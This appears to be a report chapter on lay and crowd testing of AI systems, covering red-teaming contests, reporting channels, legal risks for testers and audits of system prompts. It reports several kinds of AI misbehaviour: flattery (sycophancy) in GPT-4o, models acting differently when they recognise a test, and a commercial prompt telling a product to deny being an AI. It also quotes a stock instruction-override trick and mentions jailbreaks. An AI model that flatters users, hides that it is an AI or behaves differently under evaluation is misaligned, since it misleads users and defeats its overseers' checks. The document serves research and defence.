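The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Beat the Machine, a system that Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost described in 2015, before today's chatbots. They paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as a page with adult content that it labeled harmless. Workers earned more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. This encouraged them to look for mistakes that the classifier's owner had no reason to expect.

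The workers found more errors than the usual method of checking a sample of pages, and many more in which the classifier was confident. The errors also tended to form groups, which suggests that the classifier had missed whole kinds of page. In the usual method, however, people checked pages that somebody else had selected, so the experiment did not compare the workers with experts hunting for mistakes. It is good evidence that a paid search works better than checking a sample, but experts with the same task and rewards might have done as well or better.

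In 2023, *Adversarial Nibbler* applied a similar idea to image generators by asking the public for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful pictures (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from five models and submitted any they thought harmful, with a description of the problem. In the first round, 214 people tried the site, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-picture pairs.

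Five professional safety raters then judged each pair. About 70% of the pictures failed to get a "safe" rating from at least three of them, so participants had clearly found many real failures. But agreement depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Pairs participants reported | Pairs where at least one rater saw it | Pairs where at least three raters saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 821 | 828 | 769 |
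| Violent images | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

The raters judged every pair for every type of harm, so the columns in a row may count different pictures. For stereotypes, a majority of raters therefore confirmed at most three of the 407 reports.

Quaye and colleagues think people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. The participants may therefore have seen harms that the raters missed. They may also have reported pictures that weren't really stereotyped. Or one picture may not be enough to judge. A picture of a poor Somali village may be reasonable, but drawing every Somali village as poor is a stereotype, and a rater who sees only one picture can't tell whether the generator does that.

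Software filters rated about a tenth of the submitted pictures as safe, even though the human raters had not cleared them. Lay testers thus found failures that automated checks had missed, but again, no experts took part in the same search. "Lay" also describes the participants only loosely, because the organisers advertised mainly to academics and held events at universities such as Harvard and Carnegie Mellon.

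A much larger event took place that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, a press release from the organisers, reports that 2,244 people tested eight chatbots over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 challenges as they could, such as getting a chatbot to make an arithmetic mistake or to describe an invented city as real. They held 17,469 conversations and, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, submitted 2,702 results for judging.

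Judges accepted 76% of the submissions on faulty arithmetic, 61% on invented geography and 45% on false legal information. Contestants had much less success getting chatbots to excuse human rights violations (20%). Telling a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, a famous trick at the time, failed in all 580 attempts. Questions containing a false assumption worked best. Qatar isn't a significant iron producer, but when one contestant asked about the economic effects of its being the world's biggest, the chatbot explained that Qatar had large reserves of high-quality ore.

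Contestants made about one submission for every six conversations, and presumably chose the ones they expected to win, so the 76% doesn't measure how often chatbots get sums wrong overall. The data also can't be used to rank the companies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' caveat that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra filters.

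The event showed that a large crowd can find real failures quickly. It is weaker evidence that the crowd found new ones, because the organisers had already chosen the types of failure to look for. The contestants included 220 community college students and more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, but also many hackers, and the winner was studying computer science at Stanford. Comparing these groups' results would have been informative. The organisers' second event, in 2024, was closer to a professional evaluation, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it "less flashy and more procedural".

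Like these contests, the student trials of WeAudit, HAAC and MonitrLLM lacked a comparison group of experts who searched the same system for the same length of time.

### Failures that appear in ordinary use

People can also expose a failure without trying to test anything. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbot models released in 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

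When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. These users often left out important details, and they didn't always recognise the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. Tests in which another AI played the patient didn't predict these failures either.

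The trial is strong evidence that testing a model without users can miss a serious problem with how people use it. But the researchers found that problem, because only they knew the right answers and could count the mistakes. Participants who came away with the wrong diagnosis had no way of knowing it. Newer models may ask better questions, so the gap could be smaller today.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers thought GPT-4o's April 2025 update felt slightly off before its release, though nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, the technical term for a model's tendency to flatter and agree. The case is still a popular example of the public catching something that experts had missed. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It ran automated tests and safety evaluations, had staff try the model, and ran an A/B test, which compared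 the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, the users given the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust these positive results.

Users had also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had started training the model on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably pushed it towards flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, the company said other changes in the update may also have contributed.

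The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Public complaints came before the rollback and may well have sped it up. But OpenAI was also watching its own usage data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the complaints made.

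OpenAI agreed that the failure was real. A few experts had sensed a problem before the launch and the company overruled them, so the case doesn't show that experts couldn't have found it. Users weren't consistently better judges either, since those in the A/B test seemed happy with the same model that others complained about days later. The type of feedback may explain part of this. A thumbs-up records that someone liked one answer, whereas a complaint describes what is wrong with the model. Students in the MonitrLLM study likewise gave good ratings to some conversations that hadn't achieved what they wanted.

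Some users test chatbots as well as complaining about them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. One person who was using ChatGPT to plan a company gave it deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. Researchers use more careful versions of the same tests. Forum members disagreed about whether flattery was always a fault. Some people who were lonely or coping with trauma wanted a chatbot that affirmed them.

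### A warning that nobody was looking for

Users' public accounts of their experiences could reveal new problems. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, looked for such problems in 137,154 posts written by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. They used a program to find recurring topics in the text without a preset list, then measured how common each topic was over time.

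Most of the changes were mundane. For example, questions about logging in became rarer, and posts about organising old chats became more common. But posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The forum averaged 125 posts a day, so the therapy topic grew from roughly one post a day to four, which a casual reader could easily have missed.

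Dai and colleagues then tested how early a monitoring system could have raised an alert. Their system processes the posts in order and raises an alert when a topic becomes more than 5% more common than before. Like the test for over-represented groups in complaints, it limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often someone checks. It raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the flattery update.

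But the researchers already knew what they would find. They picked the therapy topic by hand, years after the event, and tried several versions of the system with different starting dates. The October alert was the earliest result. No version using the topics learned by March 2023 raised an alert about therapy. A topic about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought it worth watching. In 2024, an analyst looking at 64 topics would have had to decide that this particular increase mattered.

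It is also unclear how much of a head start the alert would have given. In an August 2024 safety document, OpenAI had discussed the risk that users might become emotionally reliant on GPT-4o. *The Washington Post* had covered AI therapy four days before the alert. The forum could have added evidence that the behaviour was growing, at a time when most news coverage relied on individual stories. The increase wasn't a failure in itself, since many posts came from people who said ChatGPT had helped them.

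The posts did show how strongly people felt. According to OpenAI, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages involved companionship and emotional topics. But when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints on the forum that week involved emotional support or attachment. A developer that looked only at these usage figures would have underestimated how much the change would upset people.

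### Why users may see what experts don't

Lay testers' most obvious advantage is local knowledge. Teachers in Hawai'i noticed that a chatbot had mixed up two traditional stories, a mistake that a tester in California would probably have missed. Participants in Adversarial Nibbler pointed out that image generators represented African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones, a type of failure the organisers hadn't originally listed.

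Users also have real goals. A tester checking whether a chatbot can recognise a stroke knows which symptoms matter and will describe them clearly, but a frightened person may mention a headache and forget to say that one arm feels weak. The organisers of the DEF CON event made the related point that people who tell a chatbot what they believe and prefer, including false assumptions, can accidentally steer it towards a wrong answer, much as a hacker does on purpose.

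Long use reveals harms that develop too slowly to show up in one-off prompts. An expert who tries a new model for an afternoon may find its praise pleasant or slightly annoying, while someone who has talked to it every evening for three months may have started to depend on it.

And there are a great many users. Suppose a failure happens once in a million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 test prompts is:

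1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

In April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1.2 billion people each held one conversation, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 1,200 times.

The comparison is uneven because the public makes 120,000 times as many attempts. A developer that ran three million prompts would have a 95% chance of triggering the failure at least once, and software can write and send that many. It is harder to make the prompts resemble what people really ask, and to recognise the failure among three million answers.

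The calculation also assumes that nobody knows where to look. Suppose a rare medicine comes up in one conversation in 100,000, and the chatbot gives the wrong dose in a tenth of those. That is still one failure in a million conversations overall, but a pharmacist who thinks to ask about the medicine has a 96% chance of seeing a wrong dose within 30 tries. A patient who takes it could do the same if they knew the right dose. Knowledge of the subject can therefore replace an enormous number of random attempts, and it doesn't matter much whether the tester is a professional.

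### Noise, repeats and missing people

A failure that appears 1,200 times may still go unnoticed. If one in 100 of the people who see it reports it, the company receives 12 reports. If one in 100,000 of all the other users complains about something that isn't a fault, the company also receives about 12,000 mistaken complaints, or 1,000 for every useful one. Someone would have to notice that 12 of the roughly 12,000 complaints describe the same wrong dose. This is easier if users name the medicine and include the conversation than if they only write that the chatbot gave bad advice.

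Many reports can also describe the same fault. The 1,518 pairs in Adversarial Nibbler contained 1,240 different prompts, and many of those were variations on the same idea. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts and submitted roughly 37% of all the pairs, while half of the people who submitted anything sent in three or fewer. Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a sample of the enthusiast's entries so that one person's interests wouldn't dominate the results. Without that correction, a project that seems to represent the public may mostly represent a few very active participants.

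The r/ChatGPT posts came from many different people. Most posted once, about half of each day's posts came from newcomers, and only 32 users posted more than 50 times. But Reddit's users are more likely to be young, male, white and well educated than the population as a whole. Visitors to the Adversarial Nibbler website came mainly from North America, with hardly any from Africa. A failure that affects only Swahili speakers would probably have gone unreported on both sites, however many people took part.

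Paying participants can bring in other people, but Dai (2026) points out in *Who is the public?* that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that researchers don't know how this affects who signs up. She also notes that a product's users are only one possible definition of the public. A teacher whose students hand in AI-written essays, or a patient whose doctor relies on a chatbot, may never open the app. A study of its users would miss them both, although they could describe failures that the users don't notice or don't mind.

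### Failures that users can't see

Some failures, such as bias behind a single job rejection, are invisible to the person affected. Others, such as a false result that researchers planted in a search engine, are easy to overlook.

Lay testers are less able to assess a model's advanced technical abilities. Before releasing a frontier model, OpenAI checks whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon. A lay tester can ask a chatbot to break into a company's network, but if it produces a page of convincing code, they probably can't tell whether the code would work. If it refuses, they still don't know what the model could do without its safeguards. Even a billion users wouldn't solve these problems, and it would be dangerous for the public to try the code on real networks. Specialists can test these abilities if they have a version of the model with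 the safeguards switched off, a practice network to attack and enough knowledge to judge the result.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Ordinary users might have an advantage here, since their conversations are real and the model has no reason to treat them as tests. But a user who sees bad behaviour can't tell whether the model would have behaved well in a test. To find out, someone has to give the model the same task many times, in versions that look more and less like a test, and ideally also examine its reasoning. Public reports could still give researchers a reason to investigate. If hundreds of users describe behaviour that never appears in the developer's own evaluations, either the evaluations don't cover those situations or the model can distinguish the evaluations from real use.

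## Reporting a finding and protecting the person who made it

A tester who finds a failure still has to convince someone who can fix it. The recipient of the report will probably first try to reproduce the failure, and may stop there if they can't.

### Writing a report that someone can check

Suppose a tenant in Leeds sends a chatbot company this message: "Your chatbot is telling renters they can be thrown out for no reason. Fix it before someone loses their home." The tenant may well be right. Private landlords in England lost the power to serve "no-fault" eviction notices on 1 May 2026, and a model that learned the old law could easily repeat it. But the company can't tell which model answered, what the tenant asked or whether it happened more than once. A more useful report might look like this:

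| Part of the report | What the tenant writes |
|---|---|
| System | The model name and app version shown on screen; free account, iPhone app, in England; memory and web search off; 3 December 2026 |
| Steps | Open a new conversation and paste: "I rent a flat in Leeds from a private landlord. Can he make me leave without giving a reason?" |
| Result | 14 of 40 answers said the landlord could serve a no-fault notice; all 40 are attached |
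| Correct answer | Private landlords in England can no longer serve these notices |
| Comparison | With web search on, one of 40 answers made the mistake |
| Who is affected | Private tenants in England, who may leave a home they could have kept |
| What would prove this wrong | A law that still allows the notices, or a repeat with the same version and settings that hardly ever produces the mistake |

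The company can use the last row to check the finding quickly. If the chatbot really makes the mistake 35% of the time, ten tries will all come out right only about 1% of the time (0.65^10). Ten correct answers would therefore suggest that the tenant had made an error or that the company had changed something since the test.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI failures and draws on consultations with 49 experts, including staff at several AI developers. The developers wanted to know the model's version and how the user reached it, since someone can use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. They also wanted to know where the user was, because laws differ between countries. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, so testers have to add the rest themselves.

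The comparison with web search helps the company narrow down the cause. The tenant shouldn't guess any further, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a mistake comes from the training data or the system prompt.

If an image generator produces a sexual image of a child, the tester should never include the image in a report, because even keeping a copy as proof may be a crime. The tester should follow the instructions of a specialist body, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this in only one of the 12 systems.

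### Choosing where to send it

| Recipient | Who may file | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Usually any user, though some paid programmes require an application | Whatever the company has promised, which may be nothing |
| A public incident database | Anyone | Editors decide whether to publish; the developer need not respond |
| A regulator or consumer body | Depends on the law | Ranges from a duty to report progress to no duty to read the complaint |
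| A journalist | Anyone | Nothing |

The developer is the only recipient of a report that can repair the model, but some companies have no obvious place to send one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% committed the company to a response time, compared with only 31% of those that didn't.

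There are few figures on the results of reporting. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's security programme rewarded reports of 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026. That count covers security flaws rather than bad answers, and it doesn't show a tester's chance of success because it leaves out rejected reports.

A public database keeps a failure on record even if the developer ignores it. The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous reports, but mainly collects cases that have appeared in the news. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from it, covering the period through 2024. The AI Vulnerability Database also accepts faults that haven't hurt anyone yet, so it would suit the tenant's report better. An entry can help other people recognise a pattern, but neither database can force a company to change its product.

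Regulators can demand documents and impose fines. In the EU, someone who thinks a company has misused their personal data can complain to a data protection authority. If the authority doesn't report on progress within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court. In the United States, people can report unfair or deceptive products to the FTC, which doesn't resolve individual complaints.

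A journalist can reach people who would never read a database, and public embarrassment sometimes pushes a company to act quickly, as it did with Instacart's price tests. No one knows how often a tip leads to a story, or a story to a repair. Reporters will want the full record, and a tester who fears retaliation should agree on anonymity with them before handing it over.

Someone who finds a failure that could help an attacker, such as a way to read other users' chats, should tell the developer and give it time to fix the problem before publishing. The tenant has no such reason to wait, because other renters benefit from an early warning.

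### Complaining under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act gives any person or organisation the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act in each country. The complainant needs grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, but doesn't have to be a victim. The authority must take complaints "into account" in its work, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. This duty is weak because Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't require the authority to investigate each complaint.

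In several countries it wasn't clear where to complain. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states were on the official list of contact points (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). By 17 June, nine had appointed both of the authorities they needed for AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Germany, France and the Netherlands still had only draft laws. The European Commission nevertheless calls complaints from individuals "essential" to effective enforcement (*Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*).

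The EU's AI Office handles some complaints directly. Individuals can submit them in any official EU language through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. They must give their name, contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. They receive a reference number, and the office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority.

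The tool covers two groups of systems, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The first is systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a frontier developer's chatbot app. The second is AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, including TikTok and YouTube. Complaints about most other systems, such as a bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model, should go to a national authority.

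Even a working channel is of limited use until the rules behind it apply. People can already complain about banned practices, or about a chatbot that hides that it is a machine, but the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. A wrong answer about housing law isn't in itself a breach of the Act. The tool also excludes complaints that a company has broken the rules for general-purpose models, for example by failing to assess a frontier model's most serious risks.

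### Reporting a critical incident in California

California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal. According to the legal text on CounselStack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally.

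Few lay testers will see such an incident. The definition covers events such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a frontier model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Critics complain that the law leaves out disinformation, discrimination and the systems governments use to profile people for fraud (CalMatters, 2025). It would not have covered Rotterdam's welfare model.

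The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027, so there are no results yet to judge the channel by.

### Sending one report to every affected company

All these channels assume that the tester knows whom to tell. But a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, and a company that receives a report rarely passes it to its competitors. In March 2025, a group of 34 authors proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its main parts:

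- **A standard report form.** It records the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. For bad outputs, it also gives how often they appear.
- **Legal protection.** Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Lawyers call such a promise a safe harbour.
- **Flaw bounties.** Many companies already pay outsiders for security bugs. The proposal would extend the payments to problems with safety and trustworthiness.
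- **A coordination centre.** It would receive each report and pass it to every company concerned, including those that build products on somebody else's model.

The centre would have to be careful about timing. If it told 20 companies about a dangerous trick before any of them had a fix, a leak would put all their users at risk.

Longpre and colleagues have since built the form as a website called FLARE-AI. Testers first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The site then shows only the relevant questions. The form requires six answers, while the one used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, requires as many as 20. Testers can download the finished report without sending it to anyone.

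The site also does part of the centre's job by suggesting which developers, databases and security bodies should get the report. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* confirms that anyone can use it. But according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the demonstration version can send reports directly to only a few organisations, so testers may have to send the file to the others themselves.

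There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers who tried early versions pointed out confusing terms, which the team changed, and worried that near-identical reports could flood the system. These researchers report flaws regularly, so their experience is a poor guide to how the tenant in Leeds would manage. A bill in the US House would go further and have the standards agency NIST maintain a central database of AI flaws, according to an article on TraeAI.

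### What developers accept, and why they set limits

Developers have adopted parts of the 2025 proposal, mostly for failures that resemble security bugs. Piao and colleagues found 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws, and counted which types these policies accepted or excluded:

| Type of failure | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
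| Prompt injection (planted text that takes over the model's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a confident false answer) | 1 | 6 |

The failures that ordinary users are most likely to notice are near the bottom. The tenant's report would probably count as a hallucination, which only one policy accepted. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies and found that most concerned harmful content, while the policies focused on technical flaws.

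Eight of the companies justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model, and five objected that the people reporting it couldn't reproduce it reliably. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible".

These are fair reasons for not paying a bounty. An engineer can fix a flaw that exposes customer data and confirm the fix, whereas a model that gets laws wrong may only be made to do so less often. They are weaker reasons for not collecting the reports, since a company could use them to decide what to train or test next. Some companies have a separate way to report such problems. OpenAI has a form for reporting content, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists an email address where users can report safety problems.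 But the OpenAI form does not allow anonymous reports, and Longpre and colleagues found no process for sharing what it collects with other organisations.

In March, OpenAI (2026) published rules for its Safety Bug Bounty, which covers more than a traditional security programme. It pays for some failures in which an AI agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf, does something harmful. If a stranger's text hijacks the agent, the attack must work at least half the time. A hijack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though it could affect many people if attackers used it widely. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix.

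Developers prefer to choose who tests for the most dangerous jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026), for example, offers $50,000 to anyone in its private programme who finds a universal way past its biological safeguards. There is a good reason to keep such methods from the public, but this also lets the company decide who looks for them.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's unpaid programme for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's general bounty programme is more restrictive and asks people to keep a flaw secret until the company gives written permission to publish. A tester who wants to warn the public quickly would benefit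 from reading such terms before submitting, because they let the company control the publication date.

### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

The tenant who typed 80 questions by hand into their own account faced little legal risk. The risk grows if a tester uses scripts or fake accounts, tries to bypass safeguards, or collects other people's data.

A company whose terms of service forbid these things can close the tester's account without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that the implied threat of a ban was discouraging independent safety research. For a lay tester, a ban may also mean losing years of chats, photos or contacts, so it makes sense to export everything, including the evidence, before sending a report.

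Facebook used this power against researchers at New York University. Volunteers for their Ad Observatory project installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, to share the political ads Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook told the team to stop because its terms banned automated data collection. The team continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its official advertising data, which they needed for other work.

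Facebook argued that it had to protect users' privacy under a settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied in a public letter that the settlement did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and found that it collected advertisements, not the posts of volunteers' friends. The researchers lost their accounts even though a university and national newspapers supported them. That same summer, the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch feared that Facebook would sue and ended its Instagram study, which also relied on volunteers.

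Breaking a website's terms is less likely to be a crime in the United States than it seemed in 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues warned about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal judge concluded that opening fake accounts to study discrimination would not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the Act to people who enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them. The Court didn't decide whether a company can make part of a system off limits merely by forbidding access in its terms.

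The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Act. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). A test for racial bias, for example, may not count as security research. The policy also can't stop a company from suing. Some other countries have stricter computer-misuse laws.

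Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing the technical locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and similar problems in generative AI, but the Copyright Office recommended against one in October 2024. It reasoned that the main obstacles to this research were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption couldn't change.

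A company can also sue over what testers publish. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, claiming that the group had collected data in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even winning such a case can cost more than most individuals could afford. Companies can also invoke trademark law against people who publish findings, as Flock did against DeFlock's founder.

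### Promises not to punish testers

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. HackerOne (January 2026) published a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers who adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some of their terms of service, and to support them if somebody else sues over authorised research.

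The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it but rents its chatbot from a frontier developer, a tester who probes the chatbot may still break the developer's terms. Adoption is also voluntary. A HackerOne record from May 2026 covers an older Anthropic programme (Anthropic, 2026) that the company had just closed to new reports. It lists the security safe harbour as adopted but leaves the field for the AI safe harbour blank.

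Brundage and colleagues argue that a safe harbour should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. This matters most to lay testers, who are far more likely to lose an account than to be sued. The protection would apply only to testers who follow the published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and avoid misusing sensitive information. A developer could promise this protection on its website without waiting for a new law.

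### Who counts as a researcher in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The two routes to this data have different requirements.

Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data under Article 40(4), such as records of how a recommendation system ranked posts. They apply through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a non-profit institute whose main purpose is research, so a lay tester without an institution can't apply. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

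Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts and view counts. Applicants must be independent, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and submit a plan that justifies the request, but they don't have to belong to a research organisation. The DSA doesn't define "researcher", so a careful individual could qualify. But platforms decide on the applications, and several have required an academic or non-profit affiliation. A parents' group that wanted data on TikTok's betting videos would have a better chance if it applied with a university or an established non-profit.

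Both routes cover only research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public health, elections or children. A study of betting videos shown to teenagers could qualify, but one person's complaint about their own feed would not. Chatbots are covered only if the European Commission has designated the service as a very large platform or search engine.

The right of access offers some protection against restrictive terms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its terms banned eligible researchers from scraping public data. But the DSA doesn't grant general immunity from lawsuits, and people who don't qualify as eligible researchers don't benefit from the ruling.

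Under the DSA, ordinary users can complain to their national regulator that a platform has broken the law. If a platform suspends their account over something they posted, they can appeal within the company and then take the dispute to an independent body, although its decision isn't binding. A platform could argue that these appeals don't cover bans for scraping or using fake accounts, which are the most likely reasons for a tester to lose an account.

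## Access and interfaces for public testing of frontier models

The tenant in Leeds could count how often a chatbot got eviction law wrong, but couldn't see what instructions the company had given it or how many other renters had received the same answer. The company can look up both. Users of a chatbot usually lack at least some of the following:

| What users can't see or control | Test that fails without it | Interface that would supply it |
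|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Finding out whether the company told the chatbot to behave this way | A page with the current prompt and dated older ones |
| Exact model version | Checking whether a fix worked | A version code on every answer, and some months' access to the old version |
| Memory | Reproducing an answer from another account | A blank session, and a list of the stored facts behind an answer |
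| Routing between models | Comparing two prompts that may have gone to different models | The name of the model that answered, and a way to hold it fixed |
| Repeated sampling | Estimating how often a failure happens | A button that asks the same question 50 times and saves the answers |
| Other people's results | Finding out whether a failure is common | A searchable collection of tests, and counts from the company's records |
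| What an agent did on the way | Finding the step that went wrong | A readable log of every page opened, form sent and file changed |

Programmers can already do some of this testing through an API, the channel a company provides for other programs. They can choose a dated version of a model, write their own system prompt and send the same question thousands of times. But an API normally leaves out the app's system prompt, memory and tools, so a failure seen in the app may not appear through the API. Testers who don't program need a web page that repeats a question using the app's real settings.

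The model version matters most when people pool their results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, estimated that in one week of December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 62% of conversations, Haiku 4.5 handled 22% and Opus 4.5 about 13%. At those rates, two random "Claude" conversations contributed by strangers would have come from different models about 55% of the time.

Routing can make test results misleading in a similar way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. If an app sent a larger share of women's questions than men's to its fast model, the electrician might find that women got worse advice even though each model treated men and women alike. The women would still be worse off, but the company would have to fix the routing rather than the models.

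Missing settings also limit what researchers can learn from conversations people have donated. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed 145 donated conversations with the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Character.AI's users design their own characters, but the transcripts didn't include the characters' settings. The researchers could therefore report only averages across characters, which can't show whether a bad reply came from the model or from the character's design.

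### What system prompts contain

AISPA (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance) is a method for checking whether a system prompt serves the people who use the product. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*AISPA*, 2026) applied it to 88 commercial products, including chatbots, coding assistants and agents. They took the prompts from six public collections of leaked and published prompts.

The method uses eight categories: honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for users' choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. Claude Opus 4.6 first marked every passage that might fit one of them and labelled it protective or problematic. Six trained people then checked the labels and added passages the model had missed. Finally, three experts reviewed the results and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed.

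The experts' final labels were 2,346 protective and 74 problematic. (The paper's abstract mentions 3,249 instructions, and the paper doesn't reconcile that figure with these.) All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had them under all eight headings. In 34 products, at least one instruction worked against users. One product's prompt included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

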